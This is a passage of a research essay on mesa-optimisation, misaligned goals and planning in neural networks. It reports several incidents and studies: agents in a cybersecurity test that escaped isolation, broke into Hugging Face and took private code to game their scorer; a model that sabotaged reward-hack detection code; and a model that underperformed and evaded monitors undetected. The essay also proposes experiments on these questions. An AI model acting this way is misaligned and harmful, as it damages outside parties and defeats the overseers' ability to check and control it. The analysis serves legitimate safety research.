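| B | 7, 13, 7, 13 | 0 | 9 | 9 | 1 |
| C | 12, 16, 12, 16 | 16 | 4 | 20 | 0.2 |
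| D | 10, 12, 10, 12 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |

A and B have the same error, but only A behaves as if it were aiming at the wrong number. Suppose C is a small model and D is a large model from the same family. D has a tenth of C's error, with less bias and less variance, but its error-incoherence is higher because bias fell by a larger factor than variance. A model's answers can therefore become more consistent overall while its error-incoherence rises.

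RobertM (2026) made a similar objection in *Anthropic's “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, a post on the forum LessWrong. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would count as extremely incoherent despite being almost perfect, and a broken model that always gave the same answer would count as coherent. In a reply to the post, a member of the research team agreed that the word "coherence" had caused confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name. The team member also listed things the measure leaves out, including whether a model's errors within a single attempt are related. This omission matters for goal pursuit because an agent with a wrong goal could make many connected errors during one long task.

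### Easy and hard questions

Hägele and colleagues compared Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. They grouped the questions by how long the largest model spent reasoning about them, a rough guide to difficulty. Larger models made fewer errors in every group and improved fastest on the hardest questions. As models grew, error-incoherence fell on easy questions but rose on the hardest ones, though the upward trend was noisy.

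RobertM thought the paper overemphasised the increases. In its results for Gemma 3, error-incoherence fell with size in four of the five groups of questions and rose only slightly in the hardest. Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, a co-author, replied that two of the paper's three main comparisons show a clear increase. One is an experiment with small transformers, and the other is a survey he carried out in 2023. In the survey, five people ranked 60 AI models, organisms, well-known people and institutions by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence. Those ranked higher for intelligence tended to rank lower for coherence.

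But the survey records 11 people's impressions of coherence in a broader sense, so it can't confirm a trend in models' error-incoherence. Hägele and colleagues describe the relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence as "inconsistent" in their revised blog post, which is a fair description of the results.

### Networks that imitate an optimiser

The experiment with small transformers is closest to the question of mesa-optimisation. Hägele and colleagues used a function of four numbers, written together as $x$:

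$$f(x) = \tfrac{1}{2}(x-b)^{\top}A(x-b)$$

The function is shaped like a bowl with its lowest point at $b$. The matrix $A$ makes it curve 50 times as sharply in one direction as in another, so the descent is harder. A hand-written optimiser moved downhill in small steps of fixed length, and the researchers recorded 20,000 of its paths. They trained transformers with 47,000 to 5 million parameters to predict the optimiser's next step from its current position. In the test, each network followed its own predictions for 2,048 steps from each of 4,096 starting points.

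The larger networks finished with less error. As size increased, bias fell much faster than variance, so variance made up a growing share of the remaining error. Hägele and colleagues take this as a sign that networks learn the right objective sooner than they learn to act reliably over many steps. If the same held for advanced AI, failures would more often come from blunders than from skilful pursuit of another goal.

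This may not extend to agents, partly because of how the networks were trained. They learned only to predict the next recorded step, always from positions the real optimiser had reached, so they never had to recover from their own mistakes. In the test, however, an error in one step changed the position from which the network predicted the next. Rewarding a network for reaching the bottom of the bowl would favour correcting mistakes, because it would lose reward when they built up. The experiment did not include such a network.

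It is also doubtful that these networks have an objective. Hägele and colleagues compare the set-up to training a mesa-optimiser, but the networks saw only positions and steps from one function. A fixed rule that turns each position into a step could reproduce those steps without representing the function or comparing alternatives. Variance also has a different meaning here. The networks always chose their most likely output, so running one again from the same starting point would have given exactly the same path. The variance must come from differences between starting points, and doesn't measure whether a network would change course if it tried again.

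RobertM adds that the small networks are biased because they lack ability. They miss the bottom of the bowl because they can't follow the path, which is different from competently heading somewhere else. Sohl-Dickstein replied that he did not understand the distinction, but the experiments on goal misgeneralisation depend on it. The agent that collected useless keys was clearly good at collecting keys, whereas a small network that gets stuck on the way down shows no comparable skill.

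Sohl-Dickstein also defended extrapolating from small experiments, because scaling laws for training loss have often held from toy systems up to very large models. This is a reasonable argument for measuring trends, but those laws usually describe one quantity under one kind of training. Applying the argument to advanced agents also requires assuming that the trend still holds when training changes from imitation to reward.

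In a comment on RobertM's post, David Johnston gave a more modest defence. He argued that an AI with strong general abilities and the wrong objective would usually fail consistently, like the agent that ran past the coin. Finding mostly variance is therefore some evidence against that combination. But he thought the researchers should have called it "extremely weak evidence" about much more capable systems.

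### Longer reasoning and longer tasks

The clearest trend in the paper is that error-incoherence rose with the length of a model's reasoning or the number of actions it took. Hägele and colleagues tested Qwen3 and three leading models of summer 2025 (Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini) on tasks that included difficult science questions, programming problems and questions about AI safety.

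Harder questions tend to need longer reasoning, so the researchers also compared different attempts at the same question. Longer attempts had higher error-incoherence than shorter ones, although their accuracy was similar. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* suggests that the questions, rather than the models, could explain this. A long argument could make more answers look plausible than a short one, which may only be able to support one or two. Longer attempts would then produce more varied answers regardless of who was reasoning.

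In Hägele and colleagues' experiment, models determined the length of each attempt themselves, so unusually long reasoning may be a symptom of difficulty, as when a model goes back and forth between answers, rather than a cause of inconsistent errors. When they raised the reasoning budget through the models' settings, accuracy improved and error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. More test-time compute therefore doesn't seem to make errors less consistent in general.

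A commenter on RobertM's post called the trend with length obvious, since harder tasks lead to more mistakes. But it isn't inevitable that variance takes up a larger share of the error. Suppose that at every step an agent moves a distance $m$ towards a wrong goal, and that independent random slips add $\sigma^2$ to the variance. After $T$ steps, the bias is $Tm$ and the variance is $T\sigma^2$, so

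$$\text{error-incoherence} = \frac{T\sigma^2}{T^2m^2 + T\sigma^2} = \frac{\sigma^2}{Tm^2 + \sigma^2}.$$

The random share of the error falls as the task gets longer. If $\sigma = 1$ and $m = 0.1$, it is 0.99 after one step, 0.5 after 100 steps and 0.09 after 1,000. Even a weak pull towards a wrong goal would eventually account for most of the error. Errors in reasoning about a multiple-choice question don't add up step by step like this, so the comparison is loose. Still, the rising trend is mild evidence that the tested models had no such steady pull in these tasks.

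A high share of variance can have several causes. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes*, another forum post, separates agents that lose track of earlier information, agents that fail to look for information they need, and agents that understand the situation but have badly calibrated values. To test for the first problem, the post suggests repeating the relevant information just before the decision and checking whether the failure disappears. It doesn't report any results.

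Averaging $E$ independent attempts also divides the variance by $E$ and leaves the bias unchanged. Hägele and colleagues confirmed this pattern with groups of up to 32 answers from o4-mini. For model D in the example, averaging four answers would lower error-incoherence from 0.5 to 0.2. Averaging is easy for test questions but often impossible for an agent, because many actions can't be undone and tried again.

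### Goals that the tests do not reveal

Researchers can measure bias only against a known target, such as a correct answer or a program that passes its tests. RobertM objected that this leaves out deceptive systems, which behave well in tests but intend to act differently later. Sohl-Dickstein answered that a deceptive system would produce bias, because it would consistently bring about an outcome people did not want. This is true once the system acts on its goal, but as RobertM wrote in his exchange with Johnston, it could look friendly and make only inconsistent mistakes while researchers are still testing it.

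The same problem occurs in CoinRun without any deception. The agents would have shown almost no bias if tested only on the training levels, because the coin was always where they were heading. Low bias on one set of tasks may therefore be weak evidence of what an agent would do where its goal differs from the intended one.

Variance is not always a failure either. Another commenter on RobertM's post pointed out that the best strategy in many games includes random choices. In those games, a perfect player would act differently from one match to the next while pursuing the same objective.

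Hägele and colleagues do allow for one kind of consistent failure that could remain as models improve. They divide bias into two parts:

$$\text{bias} = \text{bias}_{\text{mesa}} + \text{bias}_{\text{spec}}$$

Here $\text{bias}_{\text{mesa}}$ is the average difference between the model's behaviour and the training objective, and $\text{bias}_{\text{spec}}$ is the difference between the training objective and what people wanted. They think $\text{bias}_{\text{spec}}$ was negligible in their tasks. If engineers specify the wrong objective, however, growth could drive variance and $\text{bias}_{\text{mesa}}$ towards zero while leaving $\text{bias}_{\text{spec}}$ in place, which would produce a system that very reliably achieves the wrong goal. They therefore recommend more research into badly specified goals and reward hacking, in which a system earns reward in ways its designers did not intend.

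### Consistency of preferences

Consistency can also mean that a model's choices fit together. For example, if it prefers A to B and B to C, it should prefer A to C. *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (Jhaveri, Johnson et al., 2026) cites Mazeika et al. (2025) as showing that larger models have more internally consistent preferences. It also cites Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), who found substantial incoherence even in capable models, although reasoning reduced it.

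These findings are compatible with rising error-incoherence on hard questions. Preference tests measure how a model's choices relate to one another, whereas error-incoherence measures only how random its errors are on tasks with known answers. A larger model could have better-ordered preferences and still make mostly random mistakes on tasks that are too hard for it.

Consistent preferences also do not show that a model plans, or that it will act on those preferences throughout a long task. Brown and Young studied maze agents that ranked unfamiliar objects consistently, perhaps only because certain colours and shapes attracted them. Jhaveri and colleagues report that the personas of current language models, meaning the characters they present to users, still drift during long conversations and long agentic sessions.

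They expect models to become more consistent, partly because developers now train for it directly. One method teaches a model to behave the same way when an irrelevant detail of its instructions changes. Longer tasks may also encourage consistency, because an agent that has to recover from many setbacks benefits from responding to them in a stable way. If this forecast is right, training methods and episode length could matter as much for consistency as the number of parameters. Jhaveri and colleagues note that training for consistency can reinforce harmful traits as well as beneficial ones.

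## What deployed language models and agents show

Most of the language models described so far did short tasks, such as answering a test question or writing a line of verse, but the agents that AI companies now build from such models can work on one task for days. Developers first train a network to predict text, then reward it for finishing long tasks in which it writes out its reasoning, runs programs and reads the results. The agent can save notes and reread them later, and some systems let one agent start others and divide the work. Because these features operate together, it is hard to tell which one produces a given behaviour.

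### A planner made of a network and its notes

A transformer's depth limits its internal computation, so an agent with a long task does part of its planning in text. In July 2026, agents from OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and left a detailed record of such planning. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, examined the record with help from Redwood Research, another independent research group. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes an agent that considered a risky experiment shortly before it had to submit its work. In its written reasoning, the agent estimated that the experiment would help in fewer than 5 per cent of cases and had perhaps a 20 per cent chance of ruining its task, and decided against it.

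Another agent passed its notes to a newly started agent that had the same task and a much larger budget. The new agent learned the plan from these notes alone, took over the project and sent hundreds of assignments to others.

Hubinger and colleagues define a mesa-optimiser by what happens inside the system. A file of notes is outside the network, but it should count as part of the system if the network reads the notes back and they affect its next step. The notes then do the same job as the memory that held the Sokoban agent's plan, which changed as the agent ran and is clearly part of that system. Training by reward also acts on the network and its notes together, because it strengthens whatever ways of writing and using text led to finished tasks. The combination could therefore be an agentic mesa-optimiser even if the network never compares plans within a single pass.

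It is harder to tell whether an agent learned its objective in training. An agent's notes often repeat a goal from the user's instructions, in which case the agent may have learned to search, but its goal came from the user. The case for a mesa-objective is stronger when an agent pursues something its instructions rule out, because that goal must come from somewhere else. The source could be training, but it could also be other text the agent has read, including notes from other agents.

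Researchers can edit an agent's written plan to test whether it guides the agent, which is much easier than editing the network's internal activity. If the network has a goal that it never writes down, they still need to examine that activity.

### Learning to cheat, and what came with it

When an agent does something its developers did not want, at least four explanations are possible. It may have a stable internal goal that differs from theirs. Training may have given it a habit of seeking reward by satisfying whatever scores its work. It may be acting out a role it learned from text, such as a rogue AI or a loyal member of a team. Or it may have made an error that it would not repeat on another attempt.

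In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it with reinforcement learning in some of Anthropic's real training environments, where cheating was possible. The model learned to cheat, as they expected, but it also began to misbehave in tests unrelated to those tasks. It co-operated with people who had harmful aims and reasoned about harmful goals of its own. When asked to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the code in 12 per cent of attempts. After standard safety training on conversations, it behaved well in conversation but still misbehaved in tasks where it acted as an agent.

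A habit of seeking reward explains the cheating but not the sabotage, which earned no reward. One remedy was to tell the model in its training instructions that cheating was acceptable. The model still learned to cheat and earned reward for it, but most of the wider misbehaviour disappeared. The difference therefore probably came from what cheating implied about the character the model was playing. In pretraining text, forbidden cheating tends to appear alongside other bad conduct, so rewarding the cheating may strengthen the other conduct too.

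This is good evidence that a role learned from text played a part, but it doesn't rule out a stable goal, because a role that persisted across many tasks could have the same effects. The difference between conversations and agentic tasks suggests that no single goal controlled everything the model did, although a model that hid its goal in conversation would produce the same pattern. The researchers also gave the model knowledge of how to cheat, so the study can't show how often ordinary training would lead to this result.

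### The break-in at Hugging Face

The OpenAI agents were taking a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym. Each task asks an agent to break into a target program through one specified flaw and retrieve hidden data as proof. OpenAI had disabled certain safeguards to measure the models' full abilities, but meant to keep the agents isolated. According to METR, about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack. OpenAI's technical report says the agents gained control of parts of Hugging Face's production systems and downloaded four private code repositories.

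Impossible tasks seem to have triggered this. OpenAI reports that 198 of the 898 tasks have never been solved by any model, and that these made up 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed with one another.

The agents soon worked out how to produce the hidden data without breaking into the target program. But they had read the paper that describes the test, and concluded that the scorer would also read their records and reject answers obtained in the wrong way. OpenAI had not set up such a check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the data. METR judges that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked. METR classified the reasons given by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, and many gave more than one.

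| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions to tasks, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
| Exploring whatever turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the target program | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

About 60 of these agents were mainly trying to understand or reach the scorer, and about 30 were mainly trying to find solutions or records. An AI model classified the motives, and METR did not have time to check the classifications carefully. OpenAI's report instead stresses that the agents were looking for solutions. The two accounts overlap, because records of other attempts could reveal both the answers and how the scorer had graded them.

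Seeking reward is the explanation with the most direct support, because OpenAI found similar behaviour during training. In one case, an agent that had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original gained access to the original, copied it and received reward. Cheating became more common over the training runs that contributed to the incident. In one run that contributed to the main model, agents also probed beyond the task's limits more often, and the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication between them increased. These trends are correlations, so OpenAI would have to train a similar model without rewards for cheating to show that those rewards caused the break-in.

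Some agents volunteered for experiments that could end their own runs, so that the group could learn more about the scorer. An agent that sought only its own reward would not have taken that risk to help others. Many of the volunteers believed they had already spoiled their own chances, so they would have had little to lose. One agent hesitated because it still had a very large budget, but agreed after others pressed it. OpenAI thinks training the models to work together through an official collaboration tool made them more likely to collaborate where they should not.

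The messages probably also drew agents into a role. Of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90 per cent quickly joined in the attack. They wrote about teams, owners and vetoes, and often took up a line of work without much deliberation. One noted that the attack was outside its task, then continued because the task was impossible and its peers were taking part. A network trained to predict text might continue such a conversation as a committed team member would. In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI found that models could become more than 100 times less likely to compromise outside systems when run with the software and standing instructions used in its products. If the agents had a stable goal of breaking into systems, instructions could largely suppress it.

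The record better fits the narrower goal of passing the test. The agents worked towards this for days and changed their methods when one failed, much as a planner would. They often wrote about getting past automated checks but very rarely about deceiving people. METR did not investigate whether they would have done anything worse in other circumstances, so the record provides little evidence about goals beyond the test.

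Inconsistent error can't explain why hundreds of agents attacked the same company. But the agents weren't independent cases, because they read one another's messages and copied one another's methods. Error-incoherence compares separate attempts, so agents that share a mistaken belief will look consistent without sharing a deeper goal. Their belief in a non-existent check on their records may have been a mistake of this kind.

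### Written reasoning as evidence

Nearly everything known about these motives comes from what the agents wrote. There is some reason to trust it, because at least 20 per cent of the agents showed clear interest in altering the records of their actions but did not seem interested in altering their written reasoning. METR suggests they may have learned not to worry about scorers reading it, since OpenAI tries to avoid training on it.

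The evidence was hard to read accurately, however. Three investigators had six days at OpenAI to study about 1,300 records, many of them millions of tokens long. They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the incident. It made errors and often adopted the point of view of the agent it was describing, and the investigators could not rule out that it had misled them.

*A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* describes a model that produced layers of guesses about what others wanted it to think. Its reasoning about reward could support almost any interpretation, so even a careful reader may be unable to settle on one.

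Written reasoning has also become less informative in OpenAI's newer flagship model, GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra has more control over its written reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers pushed Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform without being detected and sometimes carry out sabotage tasks unnoticed. Most of this evidence comes from tests that instructed Astra to evade monitors. OpenAI found no sign of hidden messages in its reasoning.

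OpenAI also says that Astra is better aligned, and that it received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks. Astra may have received fewer flags because it behaved better or, if the monitor relied on what the model wrote, because its reasoning revealed less.

Looped transformers could make the problem worse because they can do more computation before writing anything. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra uses one. Several safety experts told Fortune that they were less worried about Astra than about other companies taking the method further, until nobody could follow a model's reasoning. Planning that now happens partly in a model's written notes would then happen mostly inside the network, and researchers would need probes and interventions to find it.

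### Telling the explanations apart

Each explanation predicts a different response when researchers change one thing and keep the rest the same.

| Explanation | What it predicts | A suitable test |
|---|---|---|
| Stable goal | The agent seeks the same outcome under different instructions and scorers | Vary both, then intervene on internal activity that seems to represent the outcome |
| Seeking reward | The agent's behaviour follows its beliefs about what earns reward | Change those beliefs |
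| Role from text | Behaviour changes when the framing changes, even if the rewards do not | Change the instructions or the messages from other agents |
| Inconsistent error | Separate attempts fail in different ways | Repeat the task with agents that can't communicate |

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) describe a version of the second test in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*. Aiming at what the scorer rewards and aiming at what people want produce the same behaviour whenever the two agree, as with the coin and the right-hand end in CoinRun. To separate the two aims, the researchers trained models on invented documents that led the models to believe the scorer rewarded something that conflicted with what users or developers wanted.

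One study tested versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during reinforcement learning. These versions often sided with the scorer, and did so more as training went on, according to the study's abstract in *All Science Papers*, the publication list of Apollo Research, a company that tests AI systems for deception. A fixed habit of using one trick would not change with new information about the scorer, so the models had learned something more flexible. The result doesn't show that they searched for ways to earn reward. It also doesn't describe the o3 that people used, because the tested versions had received no safety training.

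Behavioural tests are also less reliable if a model can recognise them. In a separate post on situational awareness, OpenAI notes that models' awareness of being tested has already affected alignment evaluation results.

Outside researchers can seldom run the decisive tests, which require access to the model and its training. Højmark and colleagues had access to saved versions of o3 because OpenAI took part in the study. METR could not run the main model involved in the break-in because OpenAI had restricted access to it, and OpenAI removed some details of the model's training from METR's report. The investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training. The Decoder reports that METR wants future investigations to examine whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour, and that it expects a full inquiry could take weeks or months.

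Even with access, it would be difficult to isolate a cause. CyberScoop quotes OpenAI as saying that the main model was similar in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol and that its training had promoted persistence and collaboration. About 95 per cent of the agents in the attack ran on this model, but we can't tell from that share how prone each model was to join without knowing how many runs of each OpenAI started. The main model's size probably didn't set it apart, but its persistence, its training in collaboration, the rewards it received for cheating, the impossible tasks and the minimal instructions could each have contributed. To find out which of these mattered, someone would have to train similar models repeatedly, changing one feature each time, which only a few companies could do at this scale.

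## How to build and study a clear small example

In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues warned that producing a mesa-optimiser with the systems of the time would probably take an "artificial setup specifically designed to induce mesa-optimization". They also thought the result would be hard to check, partly because researchers had limited ways of looking inside a network.

The Sokoban agents have since shown that planning doesn't need a very artificial set-up. Guez and colleagues rewarded the DRC for finishing puzzles and built no search into it, yet it learned to plan. But its standard for judging routes is spread across its weights, so nobody can locate its objective. The CoinRun agents' goal is easy to guess from their behaviour, but they may not plan at all. A clear example would be a small network that plans towards a goal that researchers can both identify and change.

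### Earlier proposals

*Concrete experiments in inner alignment* (Hubinger, 2019) proposes several experiments, including one in which the agent sees its most recent reward as part of its input. After training, the researchers change the displayed number so that it no longer matches the original reward. An agent that takes its goal from the display should switch to the new reward, while one that has stored its goal internally should keep pursuing the old reward or do badly on both. The bandit experiments did not settle whether agents store their goal or read it from their input.

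Another proposal tests whether an agent cares about anything beyond the current episode by giving it a way to raise its reward in the next one. A commenter doubted that an agent's use of this option would show a mismatched goal. Suppose a training procedure scrambles an agent's parameters whenever it fails an episode and otherwise leaves them alone. Given enough time, this should produce an agent that also tries to succeed in future episodes, so the procedure would have selected for that behaviour.

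Hubinger also suggested training an agent where several simple goals explain the reward equally well, then testing it where those goals favour different actions. He thought this might require a network with an optimiser built into one of its layers. But ordinary feedforward networks trained on CoinRun competently pursued the wrong goal, so a built-in optimiser isn't necessary. Without one, however, there is no assurance that the agents were searching.

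Matthew Barnett designed the keys and chests game in response to Hubinger's suggestions, and Langosco and colleagues later ran a version of it. Barnett wanted to test the trained agent in mazes much larger than those it had trained in, and to compare it with two hand-written agents, one that collected keys and one that opened chests, each as efficiently as possible. If the trained agent behaved more like the key collector, that would be strong evidence that it had learned the wrong goal, but it would not show that the agent searched.

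*Model Organisms of Misalignment* (2023), a research plan from a team at Anthropic, applies a similar approach to language models. The name comes from biology, where researchers study a disease in mice or flies before they understand it in people. The team proposed deliberately creating models with particular failures. In the least realistic examples, researchers train or tell a model to misbehave. In more realistic ones, the failure arises in training that merely makes it likely, then in ordinary training, and finally in training meant to prevent it. The team would start with a lot of help, which they call spoonfeeding, and gradually remove it. They also wanted to draw a "phase diagram" of how training conditions, such as the amount of test-time compute, affect the chance of a failure.

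A commenter on *Model Organisms of Misalignment* wrote that experiments with any spoonfeeding "aren't very informative". The objection is fair if the aim is to estimate how often a failure would occur without help. But a deliberate set-up can still produce something its designers did not put there. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* builds on the discovery that fine-tuning a language model on narrowly harmful data, chosen by researchers, can make it misbehave much more broadly. Experts surveyed before that discovery was published had found such a result highly unexpected.

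### Planted and emergent optimisers

A *planted optimiser* is a network that researchers build or train to contain a known search procedure. In an *emergent optimiser*, the search develops because it helps the network do its task. Researchers can use the two kinds to answer different questions, so a good study needs both.

*trying to make a treacherous mesa optimizer* describes a treacherous agent in a two-dimensional grid. The agent starts at the origin and counts as aligned if it stays close to a particular line. The example is meant to make the danger easier for sceptics to discuss by giving them something concrete, if crude, to look at. It provides no evidence that training would produce a similar agent, because a person designed this one to be treacherous.

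Planted optimisers are more useful for testing detection methods. Researchers know what the network computes and where it stores its goal, so they can check whether a probe or an intervention gives the right answer. The planted search has to be small, especially in a feedforward network, which can't reuse one routine at every step as a recurrent network can.

Only emergent optimisers can show which tasks and architectures lead to search. But nobody knows the right answer in advance, so if a method finds no search, there may be none or the method may have missed it. The Anthropic team also warn that the mechanism behind an induced failure may differ from the one that would produce it naturally. They recommend inducing the same failure in several ways and looking for conclusions that hold in all of them.

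Some networks fall between the two kinds. The transformers that learned to write out a depth-first search learned the procedure from their training data, so they are closer to planted optimisers. The small transformers that imitated a downhill optimiser were trained only on its steps, and may have learned to reproduce them without learning to search.

### What would count as a clear example

Bush and colleagues required an agent to form plans, evaluate them and act on them. A clear mesa-optimiser should meet these conditions and two more, all listed in the table.

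| Criterion | Evidence needed | Does the DRC meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| The network represents plans | Its activity predicts events several moves ahead better than the board does | Yes |
| It evaluates alternatives | It drops a route that is blocked or worse than another | Mostly |
| Its plans cause its actions | Editing the plan changes the moves | Yes |
| A separable goal steers the plans | An edit makes it plan towards something else, just as skilfully | Not shown |
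| Nobody built these features in | No hand-written search, built-in simulator, labelled plans or records of a search | Yes |

These criteria should not depend on a particular algorithm. *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (2026) includes a detailed checklist for planning in agents trained by reward. Some items are general, such as predicting several future steps and revising a plan when the route is infeasible or inferior. Others are specific to the DRC, such as storing information in the memory of its layers, or extending routes forwards from boxes and backwards from targets. A transformer could plan well without doing either, so an experiment that compares architectures should require only the general items.

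The criterion of a separable goal needs the most care. *Clarifying mesa-optimization* argues that researchers should not expect to find an optimiser as a distinct module, at least in transformers and in networks designed for images. The goal might also be spread across the network. "Separable" should therefore mean that researchers can change the goal without damaging the planning, even if they have to change activity in many places. A network that fails this test could still be a mesa-optimiser on a loose reading of the definition, but it would not be a clear example.

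Training by imitation makes it harder to say what researchers built into the network. If the expert is a search program, the network may learn from the expert's moves but must not be given the positions the expert considered and rejected. The input should never state the goal either. If it does, as in the path-finding tasks, researchers cannot tell whether training gave the network a goal of its own.

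### A proposed experiment with red targets

The following design is a proposal, and its numbers are choices rather than findings. It uses Sokoban because researchers already know how to look for plans in agents that play it. Bush and colleagues wrote that it would be helpful to understand how factors such as architecture and environment affect whether planning emerges, and this design varies several of them.

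Each level is an 8-by-8 board with four boxes and four targets, which are rings painted on the floor. In training, every ring is red and nothing else is red. Walls and other floor squares come in several other colours, so that colour is an ordinary part of the scene. The intended goal is to put boxes on rings, but "put boxes on red squares" fits the training levels equally well.

The input has to let the agent pursue either goal. Bush and colleagues gave their agent one of seven symbols for each square, including one for an empty target and one for a box on a target, so it would have no reason to use colour. The new agent would instead receive shape and colour separately, each as a simple code, and both would stay visible when a box covered the square. This would avoid giving either feature an obvious advantage, but it would not make them equally attractive, since earlier agents sometimes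 preferred colour and sometimes shape.

It would not be surprising if an agent learned the unintended goal when the designers had made it indistinguishable from the intended one. It is more important to find out whether the agent uses real planning to pursue whichever goal it learned.

| Factor | Values |
|---|---|
| Architecture | Recurrent grid network like the DRC; feedforward grid network; looped transformer with memory between moves; ordinary transformer |
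| Training mode | Reward; imitation of a solver's moves; prediction of whole game records |
| Different training levels | 900; 9,000; 90,000; 900,000 |
| Parameters | 0.3 million; 1.3 million; 5 million |

There are $4 \times 3 \times 4 \times 3 = 144$ combinations. Training each from five random starting points, or seeds, takes 720 runs.

The four architectures separate two features that the comparison between the DRC and the ResNet mixed together. Two networks process the board as a grid, and two use attention. In each pair, one repeats its computation and keeps a memory between moves, while the other does neither.

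With reward training, the network would earn points as in the earlier Sokoban experiments. With imitation training, it would learn to copy the moves of a program that solves the levels by searching. With prediction training, it would learn to predict both the next move and the next board in records from players of varying skill. Each record would begin with a marker showing whether the player finished the level. To make this last network play, a program would supply the "finished" marker and carry out the moves the network predicts.

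All runs would get the same amount of training, such as the 250 million moves that Bush and colleagues used. Their episodes lasted at most 120 moves, so an agent trained by reward on 900 levels would play each level at least 2,300 times on average. With 900,000 levels, it might play each only two or three times. Rotated copies should not count as different levels, because a network could treat them as nearly the same problem. Even without these copies, the number of levels is only a rough guide to $N$ in the environment-diversity model, since one heuristic may work in thousands of levels.

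If the diversity model is right, planning should become more common as the number of levels grows. But more levels should not help the agent learn whether to pursue rings or red squares, because the two coincide in every level. The design could show whether variety makes an agent better at planning while leaving its goal just as uncertain.

One experiment in *A Measure-Theoretic Analysis of Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) is a smaller precedent for this kind of design. Researchers trained 40 configurations of small transformers on nested plans, with three seeds each. They varied the number of layers from 2 to 12, and included a two-layer network wide enough to match the 12-layer network's parameter count to within 1.3 per cent. This let them separate the effect of adding layers from the effect of adding parameters. They found that the depth of plan a network could resolve in one go followed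 the depth of the plans in its training, regardless of how many layers it had.

The Sokoban experiment should match parameter counts in the same way. It should also keep the typical solution length constant across the four sets of levels. Otherwise, a larger set might seem to produce better planners only because it contained longer puzzles.

Five seeds per condition are enough to find common outcomes but not rare ones. If half of all runs would produce a planner, the chance that none of the five does is 3 per cent. If one run in five would, the chance is 33 per cent. Comparisons between training modes or between architectures are more reliable, because each training mode has 240 runs and each architecture has 180. Testing so many conditions also risks false positives. If none of 144 conditions produced planning but each had a 5 per cent chance of appearing to, about seven would give a false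 positive, so the researchers should repeat any promising result with new seeds.

The full experiment would involve 180 billion moves, so it makes sense to start with a pilot of 20 runs that trains the DRC-like network of 1.3 million parameters by reward on each of the four sets of levels. If none of these runs produces a planner, the researchers should fix the set-up before starting the other 700.

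### Five tests, from planning to goals

Researchers should begin by testing whether the agent plans and end by testing what it plans for, because the later results are hard to interpret without the earlier ones. They should also check that the agent can play the game before testing it for planning. The agent trained by Bush and colleagues solved 97.3 per cent of new levels from the standard set. A network that solves only a third of them has not learned the task, so finding no plans in it would mean little. Where possible, researchers should compare different networks using copies saved when they solved a similar share of levels.

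To test whether the agent uses extra time to compute, the researchers make it wait for up to five steps in new levels where the obvious first push is a mistake. If it solves more of these levels than it does without waiting, it is using the time to compute something. This test works only for the two networks with memory. For the other two, researchers can check whether the plan improves from one layer to the next.

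**Decoding plans.** Researchers use probes to predict the agent's future moves from its internal activity, and compare them with probes given only the board. They need to test several formats in which the agent might store a plan. Bush and colleagues tested whether their agent stored its plan as a list of its next ten moves. These probes had 10,240 parameters and were given the whole memory of a layer, but they did only slightly better than probes given just the board. The much smaller probes for individual squares worked far better. If Bush and colleagues had tested only the list, they might have concluded that the agent had no plan.

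A transformer may use yet another format, and each new game requires a new guess about what to look for. For Breakout, where the player knocks out bricks with a ball, Bush and colleagues suggest looking for the bricks an agent expects to remove over the next ten hits.

The researchers edit the decoded plan and check whether the agent follows the new version. To test whether the agent evaluates alternatives, they should also make its preferred route look blocked and see whether it adopts the next best one. They need to use varied test levels. Bush and colleagues used 200 levels for each of their main interventions, but made them by rotating and reflecting 25 originals, so the results covered fewer than 200 distinct situations.

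A goal-swapping experiment aims to make the agent plan towards blue squares instead of whatever it normally seeks. If the agent seeks red, swapping its red and blue inputs would do this trivially. The agent would push boxes onto blue squares because it detected them as red, and its goal would be unchanged. The cheese experiments had a similar problem, because changing where the network detected cheese redirected the agent without revealing a stored preference.

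A convincing edit would therefore have to act after the network has encoded the colours. Probes should still classify the blue squares as blue, while the decoded plan leads boxes to them. The same edit should work in many new levels, wherever the blue squares are, and the agent should still avoid trapping boxes about as well as before. If researchers must choose a new edit for each level, they are controlling the agent's destination but have not found the rule it uses to choose one.

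To separate colour from target, the final levels contain four blue rings and four plain red squares, and the researchers record where the boxes end up. In some of these levels, a box pushed straight towards the nearest red square gets stuck, so the agent has to plan ahead to fill the red squares. An agent merely attracted to red would fail to do this, while one that took the long way round and filled them would be planning skilfully for a goal its designers did not intend. The plan decoded before that agent moves should lead to the red squares, and the edit from the goal-swapping test should be able to redirect it.

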